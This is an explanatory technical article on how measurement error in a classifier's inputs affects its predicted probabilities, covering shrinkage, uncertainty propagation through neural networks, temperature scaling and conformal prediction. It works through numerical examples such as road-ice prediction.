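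A thermometer's specification describes how readings scatter around a true temperature. Averaging over plausible true temperatures requires the reverse, the spread of true temperatures given one reading, which also depends on how common each temperature is. Suppose road temperatures on winter nights follow a bell curve with a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 1°C. A road at 0°C and a road at −2°C would each need a one-degree error to produce a reading of −1°C. But roads at 0°C are about seven times as common, so the true temperature is probably higher than the reading.

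If m is the mean of the true temperatures, τ² their variance, σ² the variance of the noise and x the reading, the plausible true temperatures follow a bell curve with

mean = m + k(x − m), variance = kσ², where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here k is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the mean is 3 + 0.8 × (−4) = −0.2 and the variance is 0.8. Moving the estimate towards the overall mean in this way is called shrinkage. With these values, the rule for ice gives a logit of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 2.7, and an average probability of about 69%, compared with 87% before.

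A noisier thermometer can change the predicted class. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, then k is 0.5, the plausible true temperatures centre on 1°C, and the probability of ice is about 33%.

*Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* (Martin and Elster, 2021) gives the same formula for the inputs of a neural network, with m equal to zero. Its experiments used a flat prior, which treats all true values as equally common, so k equals 1 and there is no shrinkage, as in the calculation that gave 87%. A flat prior does little harm when the noise is small compared with the natural variation in the input.

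Because of shrinkage, the right prediction from a reading also depends on the distribution of true values. Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, show that the prediction cannot be calculated without that distribution, even by someone who knows exactly how the outcome and the readings each depend on the true value.

### What a network learns from noisy readings

So far the classifier's rule has been correct for true temperatures. Most developers never see true values, and train their networks on readings from the same kind of sensor that the system will use. Minimising log loss then moves the outputs towards the class frequencies among cases with the same reading. If 69% of the roads with a reading of −1 are icy, a flexible enough network with enough data learns to output 69%. These frequencies already average over the plausible true temperatures, so the developers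 don't have to specify the noise or the distribution of temperatures.

The probability already accounts for measurement error if new readings have the same kind and amount of error as the training readings, and the true values have the same distribution as in training. Carroll, Delaigle and Hall conclude in *Nonparametric Prediction in Measurement Error Models* that the error rarely needs to be addressed when future readings have the same error distribution.

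The table compares the rule for true temperatures with what a network would learn from the thermometer whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree:

| Temperature | Probability of ice if this is the true temperature | Probability of ice if this is the reading |
|---|---|---|
| −2°C | 99.9% | 89% |
| −1°C | 98% | 69% |
| 0°C | 73% | 40% |
| 1°C | 12% | 16% |
| 2°C | 0.7% | 5% |

The learned curve is flatter, with a logit that falls by about 1.2 per degree instead of 3. Shrinkage multiplies the slope by 0.8, which gives 2.4, and averaging over the remaining spread then divides this by 1.96.

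When a model predicts a number along a straight line, only the shrinkage affects the slope. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) gives the standard result that, under classical error, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by k. If the true slope is 2 and k is 0.8, the fitted slope is 1.6. Berkson error leaves the slope of a straight line correct on average, but it still flattens a classifier's curve because the classifier's probabilities are still averaged over the true values.

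The flatter curve misdescribes how ice depends on temperature, but it gives the right probabilities for someone who has only the noisy reading. An engineer who then adds the thermometer's noise to the input and averages the outputs counts that noise twice. For a reading of −1, this lowers the probability of ice from 69% to about 66%. Applying the full correction again, including the shrinkage, lowers it to about 47% and changes the predicted class.

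When a network has several inputs, noise in one also affects how the network uses the others. Gruber and colleagues explain that a model attributes part of a noisy feature's effect to related features with less error. If the noise is strong enough, the noisy feature is effectively missing from the model.

The probability is complete, but it doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the sensor. Suppose a reading leaves two true temperatures equally likely, one with a 90% chance of ice and the other with 50%. The network outputs 70%, so the outcome has a variance of 0.21. By the law of total variance, which Gruber and colleagues apply to input errors, 0.04 of that variance comes from not knowing the true temperature. A perfect thermometer would remove this part, but a network trained on the readings gives only the total.

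Researchers disagree about whether to correct for noise when it stays the same. The statistician John Buonaccorsi argued against it, because future predictions will also use noisy readings. But *MEBoost* (2017), which presents a method for choosing variables under measurement error, found in simulations that correcting reduced the prediction error even on noisy inputs. Jiang and Ma call learning directly from the readings natural and valid, but they predicted substantially better when they used what they knew about the relation between the readings and the true values. Such knowledge helps most when data are scarce. With plentiful data, a flexible network can learn the relation from the readings, so correcting for the noise helps much less.

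### When the readings in use are different

Luijken and colleagues simulated what happens when the noise changes after training. They fitted a logistic regression with one input to 2,000 cases, tested it on another 2,000, and repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of conditions. They measured the calibration slope, which is how much the true log odds change per unit change in the model's logit. The slope should be 1, and a slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme.

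| Random noise in use, compared with training | Median calibration slope | AUC in training | AUC in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| More | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Less | 3.11 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With a slope of 0.38, a stated probability of 98% corresponds to a true frequency of about 82%, if the model is right on average. With a slope of 3.11, a stated 62% corresponds to about 83%. Switching to a better sensor improves the ranking of cases, which the AUC measures, but makes the probabilities too cautious until developers retrain or recalibrate the model. Refitting the model to the new readings brought the slope back to 1, however noisy the readings were. Luijken and colleagues conclude that a difference in measurement error between training and use causes miscalibration, while measurement error in itself does not.

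The tuberculosis records contain such a difference. Developers may know the culture results when they train the network, but these results usually arrive too late to be used in the prediction.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, added noise to the inputs of already trained networks, including classifiers for heart disease and handwritten digits. As the noise increased, they tracked the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. The score measures how much worse the predictions get, but not whether the network has become overconfident. In simulations by Luijken and colleagues, a model refitted to noisier readings had about the same total Brier score as one that was not, although only the model that was not refitted was miscalibrated.

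Noise can also vary from reading to reading. Suppose half of the road thermometers are exact and half have noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The noisy thermometers show −1 more often, so about two thirds of the readings of −1 come from them. A network trained on all the readings would output about 55% for a reading of −1. This is correct on average, but the probability is 98% if the thermometer is exact and 33% if it is noisy. The network can output different probabilities for the two kinds only if its input also indicates how noisy the thermometer is, for example by identifying the sensor.

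Carroll and colleagues show that prediction is still possible when data come from several laboratories whose errors differ, but only if researchers can estimate the error in future readings. One way to do this is to measure some objects twice. The variance of the error is then half the variance of the differences between the paired readings.

Repeated readings do not reveal a systematic error, because an offset that affects both readings cancels in the difference. A constant offset is harmless if it was also present in training, since the network learns how the classes relate to the shifted readings. An offset that appears only after training shifts the probabilities. In the simulations, adding 0.25 to an input with a natural standard deviation of 1 made the logits up to 0.22 too high on average. With an error of 0.22, a stated 50% should be about 45%.

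Larger offsets can reverse a prediction. If the rule for ice is correct for true temperatures and the thermometer starts to read 2 degrees too low, a road at 1°C gets a 98% probability of ice instead of the correct 12%. Averaging over random noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree around the reading lowers this only to 87%, because the average is still centred on the wrong temperature.

Missing inputs cause a similar problem when the gaps are not random. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) examines clinical measurements that doctors take only for some patients, depending on the patient's characteristics or disease. Developers often train on complete records alone. Gruber and colleagues show that the model then learns the true probability multiplied by

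P(recorded | class, other inputs) / P(recorded | other inputs)

Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and doctors order a blood test for 90% of those who have it and 30% of those who don't. Then 18% of all these patients have both the disease and a test result, and 24% have a result but no disease. A model trained only on records that include a test result would start from a disease probability of 18/42, or 43%, before taking the result itself into account. If the hospital later tests everyone with these symptoms, the model will still start from 43%, although the correct starting probability is then 20%.

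## Methods that carry input uncertainty through a network

An engineer who knows how far a reading may be from the true value can include that uncertainty in the class probabilities. Some methods use an already trained network, while others change the training or the type of model. Methods of the first kind assume that the network gives the right probabilities for error-free inputs. If the network was trained on equally noisy readings, they would count the noise twice.

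### Sampling possible inputs

Metrologists have a standard reference for this kind of problem, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM. Bilson and colleagues explain that the guide propagates standard deviations with a linear formula, while its Supplement 1 propagates whole distributions by Monte Carlo sampling. For a classifier, the sampling has four steps:

1. Describe the plausible true inputs behind the reading as a probability distribution, including any correlation between their errors.
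2. Draw one set of inputs from that distribution, run the network on it and record the class probabilities.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Average the recorded probabilities to get the prediction. Their spread shows how much the prediction depends on measurement error.

The guide covers quantities such as lengths and temperatures, but not models that output a class. For these models, Bilson and colleagues propose treating the full list of class probabilities as the result, just as the guide treats the distribution of a quantity.

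Sampling works with any network, even one whose weights the user cannot see. It requires one run of the network per draw, and the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) used between a thousand and a million draws on a small network that estimates the condition of batteries. Going from a thousand to a million draws reduced the error in the average output by a factor of about 32.

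The accuracy of the result depends on how well the distribution in the first step describes the measurement errors. Adding independent noise to every input is a common shortcut, but it misses errors that inputs share. For example, a satellite's readings in different colour bands all depend on the same estimate of haze, so an error in that estimate shifts them together.

When the uncertain inputs are yes-or-no values, a program can run the network on every combination instead of drawing random samples. Suppose a network gives a tuberculosis patient a 90% chance of cure if the smear test is truly negative and 60% if it is truly positive. If the test came back negative and has a 20% chance of being wrong, weighting the two predictions by 80% and 20% gives an 84% chance of cure. Kheirandish and colleagues developed a method for such errors and report that it was better than Monte Carlo dropout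 at flagging the patients their network misclassified. The number of combinations doubles with each uncertain input, so ten uncertain inputs require 1,024 runs.

A related technique also runs a network on altered inputs, but to estimate confidence for image classifiers that return only their top class. In *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, Pitas and Arbel (2024) submitted up to 50 altered versions of each image, counted how often the label stayed the same, and converted that share into a probability with a formula fitted on labelled images. For one network on CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error was 2.7% with random rotations, 4.4% with Gaussian noise, and 6.8% when every answer was treated as certain.

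The derivation aims to recover the softmax probability for the original image. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 4 and the added noise gives it a standard deviation of 3. The predicted label then stays the same in 91% of the noisy draws, and the formula converts this back to the network's original 98%. Averaging the softmax probability over real measurement error of that size would give 87%. The technique can therefore estimate a softmax output that the user can't see, but it does not include the uncertainty from the camera's measurement error.

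### Linear propagation with derivatives

The guide's linear formula replaces the many runs with a single calculation:

variance of the output ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

Here J is the row of derivatives of the output with respect to each input, and Jᵀ is the same derivatives written as a column. The matrix Σ has the variances of the input errors on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Standard software calculates J with one backward pass through the network for each output, so the method takes very little computation.

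Suppose a classifier estimates the chance of ice from the road's surface temperature T and the dew point D, the temperature at which moisture in the air condenses. Both are in degrees Celsius, and the rule is correct for true values:

logit of ice = 5 − 3T + 4D

The derivatives of the logit with respect to the two sensor readings are −3 and 4. If the sensors' errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.6, the logit has a variance of 9 × 0.36 + 16 × 0.36 = 9 and a standard deviation of 3. If a shared calibration fault gives the errors a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.18 and the variance of the logit falls to 9 − 24 × 0.18 = 4.68. The errors then partly cancel, because the logit falls with one reading and rises with the other.

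Each derivative of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the corresponding derivative of the logit. The table compares the formula with numerical integration for independent errors and a surface temperature reading of −1°C. The decision boundary, where p is 50%, is at a dew point of −2°C.

| Dew point reading | Network's output | Standard deviation of each sensor | Standard deviation of p, linear formula | Standard deviation of p, correct | Correct average of p |
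|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1°C | 98.2% | 0.06 | 0.0053 | 0.0056 | 98.1% |
| −1°C | 98.2% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 87.4% |
| −2°C | 50% | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 50% |
| −2°C | 50% | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 50% |

The formula works well for the precise sensors and badly for the others. The value of 0.75 in the last row is impossible, because a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The error arises because the formula extends the steep slope at the boundary in a straight line, well past 0 and 1.

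At a dew point of −1°C the formula errs in the other direction. The probability curve is nearly flat there, so the formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.05, although about 9% of the plausible true values lie on the other side of the boundary. It also leaves the average at 98.2%.

One remedy is to apply the formula to the logit and average the softmax afterwards. This is exact for the ice rule, whose logit is linear in the inputs, but it can fail completely in a network with ReLU units. Suppose a network's logit for ice is 4 when the surface temperature is below 0.1°C, and falls by 10 for every degree above that because a ReLU unit switches on. At a reading of 0°C the unit is off, so the derivative is zero and the formula gives an uncertainty of zero.

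If the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, there is a 16% chance the true temperature is above 0.5°C, where the network would predict no ice. The correct average probability of ice is about 82%, but the linear method gives 98%.

### Means and covariances, layer by layer

Another approach follows the mean and covariance of the signals through the network one layer at a time. It starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and alternates between two operations:

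1. In the linear part of a layer, with weights W and offsets b, a mean μ becomes Wμ + b and a covariance Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
2. For the activation function, such as ReLU, the method assumes that the incoming signals follow a bell curve and calculates the mean and covariance of what comes out.

If a ReLU unit's input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its output has mean

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

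where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to the left of a point. For the reading of 0°C, the unit's input is T − 0.1, which has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean output is then 0.153 rather than zero, because the unit has a 42% chance of being on. The logit has a mean of 2.47 and a standard deviation of 2.57.

Treating that logit as normally distributed and averaging the softmax over that distribution gives a probability of about 79%, close to the correct 82%. The two differ because the true logit never exceeds 4, so its distribution is not normal.

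The covariances between units are harder to calculate. Some earlier methods ignored them and tracked only the variances, which in the two-sensor example would mean using 9 instead of 4.68. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) derives the covariance as a series of terms. For ReLU units, the first term multiplies the incoming covariance by both units' probabilities of being on, where the linear method would use one or zero for each unit. In a test on a pair of ReLU units, the largest error was 0.0004 with four terms and 0.116 with an earlier approximation.

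Wright and colleagues also tested the whole method on a network for handwritten digits, using 75,000 random draws per case as the reference. For the ten logits, the ratio of the sampled variance to the calculated variance averaged 1.001 to 1.009. An older method that replaces the network with a piecewise-linear approximation had ratios of 1.38 to 1.73, so it understated the variance considerably.

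This accuracy takes a lot of computation. A layer of 1,000 units has a covariance matrix with a million entries, and passing it through another layer of that size takes about as much arithmetic as 1,000 ordinary runs of the layer. Sampling therefore takes less computation if a few hundred draws are enough. The method also stops at the logits, because its formula does not apply to the softmax. Developers also have to replace or rewrite common components such as pooling layers.

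For networks with a single hidden layer, Thompson and McCrory removed the approximation in January 2026 by deriving closed-form formulas for the mean and variance of the output. If the input errors are normally distributed, the signals entering the first ReLU layer are exactly normal too, and the formulas need only the standard one- and two-dimensional normal integrals. Their battery network had two inputs and 12 hidden units. For 40 test batteries, the sampling estimates approached the formulas' values at the expected rate as the number of draws grew.

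The exact result does not extend to deeper networks, because the signals after the first ReLU layer no longer follow a normal distribution. Thompson and McCrory worked on regression, so for a classifier their formulas would give the mean and variance of a logit, and the softmax would still have to be approximated. They did not compare how much computation their method and sampling require. The covariance formula has to be evaluated for every pair of hidden units, which means 66 evaluations for 12 units and about half a million for 1,000.

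In both studies, agreement with sampling shows that the calculation is correct for a fixed network. All of these methods rely on the network being right, because if it is wrong, they accurately carry the input error through the wrong function.

### Training on possible true inputs

Errors-in-variables networks deal with the noise during training. They try to learn how the outcome depends on the true input, even though the training data contain only readings. Martin and Elster do this as follows:

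1. For each training example, draw five possible true inputs around the reading.
2. Run the network on all five and calculate the probability that each run gives to the recorded outcome.
3. Average the five probabilities and take minus the logarithm of the average as the loss.

The errors-in-variables loss averages the probabilities across draws before taking the logarithm, and this order matters. Suppose four of five draws give the correct outcome a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.1. The average probability is 0.74, so the loss is 0.30. If developers instead added noise to the training inputs, each draw would have its own loss, and the average loss would be 0.54. Most of that comes from the fifth draw, although it is probably not the true input. Adding noise therefore pushes the network towards a flatter function, while the errors-in-variables loss depends mostly on the draws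 that give the correct outcome a high probability.

To make a prediction, the program again draws possible true inputs, runs them through the network with randomly drawn weights, and reports the average and spread of the outputs. If developers switch to a more or less precise sensor, they can change the distribution of the input draws instead of retraining the network.

Martin and Elster tested the method on problems where a network predicts a number, checking how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true function value. On a simple curve with the largest input noise, the intervals contained it 72% of the time with an ordinary dropout network and 91% with the new method. On a harder function with five inputs, the figures were 42% and 79%, but the typical prediction error was slightly higher with the new method, at 0.85 compared with 0.80. The new method took about twice as long to train.

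The design of the comparison guaranteed part of this gain, because the ordinary network's intervals included only uncertainty about its weights. Even so, 79% is well below 95%.

The method also needs outside information about the noise. When Martin and Elster let the training procedure estimate the input noise freely, the estimate often fell to zero. They prevented this by fixing the ratio between the input noise and the output noise in advance. Someone who has calibrated the sensor can supply a good value, but with a wrong one, the method attributes too much of the uncertainty to one source of noise and too little to the other.

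### Giving the network the standard deviation

Giving the network the typical size of the measurement error as a second input seems simpler. A road classifier would receive both "−1°C" and "standard deviation 2 degrees", and could learn to make less confident predictions when the standard deviation is high. A flexible network should learn this if the training data include readings of varying precision, because expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies.

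In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) tested ordinary networks and several Bayesian or similar versions, all with one input channel for the data and another for its standard deviation. They used two small datasets, Two Moons (artificial points in two interleaved crescents) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). They trained each network at one noise level, then raised the standard deviation in the second channel to see whether the network's confidence fell.

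Only an ensemble of five networks and Flipout, a form of variational inference, clearly became less confident on both datasets. Confidence changed little for the ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout and a variant that drops individual weights. On Two Moons, the noise signal went from 0 to 2.0 after training at 0.2.

Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich also trained the Two Moons networks on several noise levels, which should have made the task easier to learn. With five levels, most methods' predictions stayed highly confident regardless of the noise signal. The exception is Flipout in the paper's text but the ensemble in a figure caption. The results for calibration error were inconclusive, and the researchers describe their study as small and mostly observational.

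The design of the test offers a simpler explanation for both findings. As the set-up is described, the first channel received the original data point and only the second contained the simulated noise. If so, a high value in the second channel did not make the class harder to predict, and a network trained on many noise levels should ignore it. A network trained on a single level could not learn how the noise level related to the class. The ensemble and Flipout may have become less confident because the higher values were unfamiliar.

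The experiment therefore shows that an extra input alone does not make a network respond sensibly to noise. A fairer test would add varying amounts of noise to the data themselves, give the network the correct amount each time, and check its probabilities separately at each noise level.

### Modelling the readings of each class

Generative classifiers avoid propagating input uncertainty by modeling the readings each class produces, then using Bayes' theorem to find the probability of each class given a reading. Quadratic discriminant analysis models each class as a multivariate normal distribution with its own mean and covariance. If the true inputs of a class have covariance Σ₁ and the measurement error has covariance Σ₂, the readings have covariance Σ₁ + Σ₂.

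Suppose two equally common classes have true values centred on 0 and 4, each with a variance of 1. With a perfect sensor, a reading of 1 gives the first class a probability of 98%. If the sensor's error has a variance of 1, the total variance is 2 and the probability falls to 88%. With an error variance of 4, it falls to 69%. The calculation is exact and needs no sampling, and the user can change the error variance for each reading.

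The land-cover study at the National Physical Laboratory used a Bayesian version of this classifier, which also averages over the uncertain means and covariances. *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models* describes the data in detail. For 189,142 pixels in Scotland, the researchers took reflectance in ten spectral bands from two satellite images, one from June 2020 and one from June 2021. To represent the uncertain aerosol level, they drew 25 possible values for each image and repeated the whole atmospheric correction with each one. This preserves the correlation between the bands, because one aerosol value affects all ten.

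Such maps feed into other calculations, including national greenhouse gas accounts, so overconfident pixel classifications can distort later results. Suppose a pixel has a 70% chance of being forest, which stores 100 ± 10 units of carbon, and a 30% chance of being cropland, which stores 20 ± 5. Bilson and colleagues' formulas give an estimate of 76 ± 38, whereas using only the most probable class would give 100 ± 10.

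Between the 2020 and 2021 tests, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.2% to 5.7% and its normalised log loss from 0.08 to 0.57, while its predicted uncertainty stayed low. A calibrated classifier with a 5.7% error rate could not have had such a high log loss unless a single class covered more than about 80% of the test pixels. The probabilities for 2021 were therefore almost certainly miscalibrated, even though the model allowed for aerosol error.

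The model handled measurement error less flexibly than the two-class example did. The researchers estimated the sum of the two covariances directly from the 25 versions of the training data, without separating natural variation from measurement error, so the classifier cannot widen its curves for an unusually hazy image. With plenty of training data, the classifier becomes the same as ordinary quadratic discriminant analysis, and the two performed almost identically.

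The study also compared the Bayesian classifier with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and with neural networks. Both did better than the Bayesian classifier when the training and test data came from the same year. When the years differed, the Bayesian classifier had the lowest and most consistent Brier score. It also took much less computation to train. It outperformed the others on artificial data with 10 or 50 inputs, but the researchers had generated those data from bell curves, as the model assumes.

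These results do not measure the benefit of including aerosol error, because every competing method also received it. The researchers trained a separate copy of each competitor on each of the 25 versions of the data and averaged the predictions. The model left out errors in the labels, every measurement error other than aerosols, and uncertainty about the choice of model. The study does not show which of these omissions caused the overconfidence in 2021. The bell curve was clearly a poor description of cropland, which includes both bare soil and growing crops in June.

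The change of year may have mattered more than any of these. A field that was bare on 1 June 2020 could have been green a year later, and covariances learned from a single image do not capture such changes. To separate the causes, researchers would have to add or remove one source at a time, for example by training on images from several years while keeping the classifier and aerosol samples the same.

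## Calibration and conformal prediction when the model is wrong

Developers can check how often their classifier is right even if they cannot list every plausible model family or describe every measurement error. They set aside a calibration set, a batch of labelled cases not used in training, and adjust the classifier's outputs to fit its record on those cases without changing the classifier itself. That record includes mistakes from any source, whether the wrong model family, too little data or a noisy sensor.

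### Temperature scaling

The simplest adjustment divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature:

1. Train the classifier as usual and fix its parameters.
2. Run it on the calibration set and store the logits and the true classes.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average log loss when the softmax receives the logits divided by T.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by the same T.

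The satellite pixel with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 had a 0.659 probability of forest. With T = 2, the logits become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05, and the probabilities become 0.502 for forest, 0.304 for cropland and 0.194 for grassland. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the accuracy stays the same.

Suppose a two-class network gives its predicted class a logit lead of 4 on every calibration case, which means 98.2% confidence, but is right on only 88% of them. The log odds of 88% are about 2, so the best temperature is about 4/2 = 2.

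Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that there is only one best temperature if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes the probability of the predicted class toward 1 for every input. Even a classifier that is wrong 2% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 calibration cases. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

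Wrong labels in the calibration set can lead temperature scaling to make a classifier underconfident. If a two-class network is right 95% of the time but 20% of the labels are flipped at random, it will agree with only 77% of them (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), and temperature scaling would lower its confidence toward 77%. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025), a thesis on medical images, corrects for this with an estimate of the label noise. In the example, the corrected accuracy is (0.77 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 95%.

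### How well calibrated current models are

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the networks of that time were more accurate than older ones but badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters fitted the calibration set too closely and raised the error to 25.5%.

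Like Błasiok and colleagues, Guo and colleagues link the overconfidence to networks that fit their training examples almost perfectly and then lower the training loss further by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss got worse.

Newer image classifiers can be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in the three recent designs it compared with three older ones on ImageNet. One of the recent designs, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older design, the Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), but had a higher calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

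The researchers then tested the networks on corrupted photographs. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, so it made the older networks more overconfident but brought the recent ones, which had been underconfident, closer to calibration. Temperature scaling had removed the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of corruption. For a recent network called EVA, the calibration error under the most severe corruption was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

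These results did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the networks on medical images. When they corrupted pictures of skin lesions, calibration got worse along with accuracy for every design, including the recent ones. They suspect the robustness on ImageNet came from earlier training on huge numbers of similar photographs.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes overconfidence as the usual form of miscalibration. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that reconstruct scenes from images, and found them overconfident wherever it could compare their reconstructions with the true geometry. They were most overconfident where their confidence was highest.

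Researchers often ask language models to state their confidence. Mattei and Loureiro report that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can undo this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while one human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four answers and stating 25% confidence.

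A score worse than that baseline does not prove miscalibration, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right on 70% of the questions and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. But no calibrated model can average more than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 shows that it was miscalibrated. It was strongly overconfident on spatial questions and on questions about the exact wording of books, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

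A model's confidence can also be informative without being calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then attempted 87 of them. Its stated probabilities had an AUC of 0.714, so they ranked the problems better than chance, whether or not they were calibrated.

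### Calibrated on average, wrong about a group

Suppose a classifier assigns 80% confidence to its prediction for each of 1,000 scans. Of these, 800 come from hospital A, where it is right 85% of the time, and 200 come from hospital B, where it is right 60% of the time. Overall it is right on 680 + 120 = 800 scans, or 80%. The expected calibration error is therefore zero, even though 80% is too low for hospital A and too high for hospital B.

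A single temperature cannot fix this, because it adjusts the probabilities for both hospitals' scans in the same way. Developers who know which hospital each scan comes from can fit a separate temperature for each hospital, here about 0.8 for A and 3.4 for B. This is the simplest form of group calibration, which requires the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies within each chosen group.

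Each group needs its own labelled cases. The standard error of the 60% estimate is 3.5 percentage points with 200 scans from hospital B and 11 points with 20. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as sex or type of scanner, define 1,024 groups, many of which would be almost empty. Developers also have to know which attributes matter.

This difficulty arose in the audit of 3D reconstruction models. A correction with two constants per model and dataset removed most of the overconfidence. It was right for each dataset as a whole but not for individual scenes, because errors spread more widely in some scenes than in others. The researchers could not predict that spread without labels from the scene.

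Average calibration can also hide large errors in small groups. In the trial where 1% of patients took both drugs, the best additive model was wrong by almost 90 percentage points for those patients, but its average calibration gap over all patients was only about 3.6 points. Grefsrud and colleagues point out that any measure averaged over a whole test set is insensitive to outliers because ordinary cases dominate it.

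### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the probabilities with a set of classes, and guarantees how often that set contains the true one. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%, and set aside n labelled calibration cases.
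2. For each calibration case, calculate a score that is high when the classifier does badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that it gave to the true class.
3. Sort the scores and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call its value q.
4. For a new input, calculate the score that each class would have if it were the true one, and output every class whose score is at most q.

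With 999 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is 1,000 × 0.9, so q is the 900th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the output includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For the satellite pixel with probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, the set is forest and cropland. A pixel with a probability of 0.95 for forest gets forest alone.

The proof needs only a ranking argument. If we knew the new case's true class, we could calculate its score and add it to the calibration scores, making 1,000 in total. If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any position from smallest to largest. The output includes the true class whenever the new score is no higher than the 900th smallest calibration score, which puts it among the 900 smallest of the 1,000. This happens with probability 900/1,000, or 90%. Ties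 can only increase that probability.

This argument holds even if the classifier is wrong, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are noisy readings if the calibration readings and the new ones have the same noise.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. The long-run coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the true class) usually lies between 88% and 92% with 999 calibration cases, and between 83% and 95% with 99.

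### The cost of a wrong model

Prediction sets from a bad classifier still contain the true class 90% of the time, but they may be useless. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case, in which the scores are random noise. Each set is then a random selection of classes, so with ten equally common classes, the sets must contain about nine on average to include the true one 90% of the time.

More realistically, suppose a two-class network always gives one class a probability of 99.9%. If it is wrong on 15% of the calibration cases, about 150 of the 999 calibration scores are 0.999 and the rest are 0.001. The 900th smallest score is 0.999, so every set contains both classes. If the network is wrong on 8%, the 900th smallest score is 0.001 and every set contains one class. Coverage is then 92%, but the sets show no sign of uncertainty in the 8% of cases that the network gets wrong.

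A stricter guarantee usually means larger prediction sets. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a medical system that guarantees 99% coverage but returns seven possible diagnoses. The guarantee holds only if developers fix the coverage level before looking at the data, so they cannot lower it after seeing such a result without losing the guarantee.

### Coverage within groups

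Suppose 90% of a camera's images are clear and 10% are blurred. If the prediction sets contain the true class for 95% of the clear images and 45% of the blurred ones, their overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. This meets a 90% coverage guarantee, even though the sets miss the true class for 55% of the blurred images.

Average coverage limits how common such failures can be. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives limits of this kind from Markov's inequality. If at most 10% of all sets miss the true class, then at most 0.10/0.55, or 18%, of images can have coverage of 45% or less, though the bound does not identify which images these are. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data.

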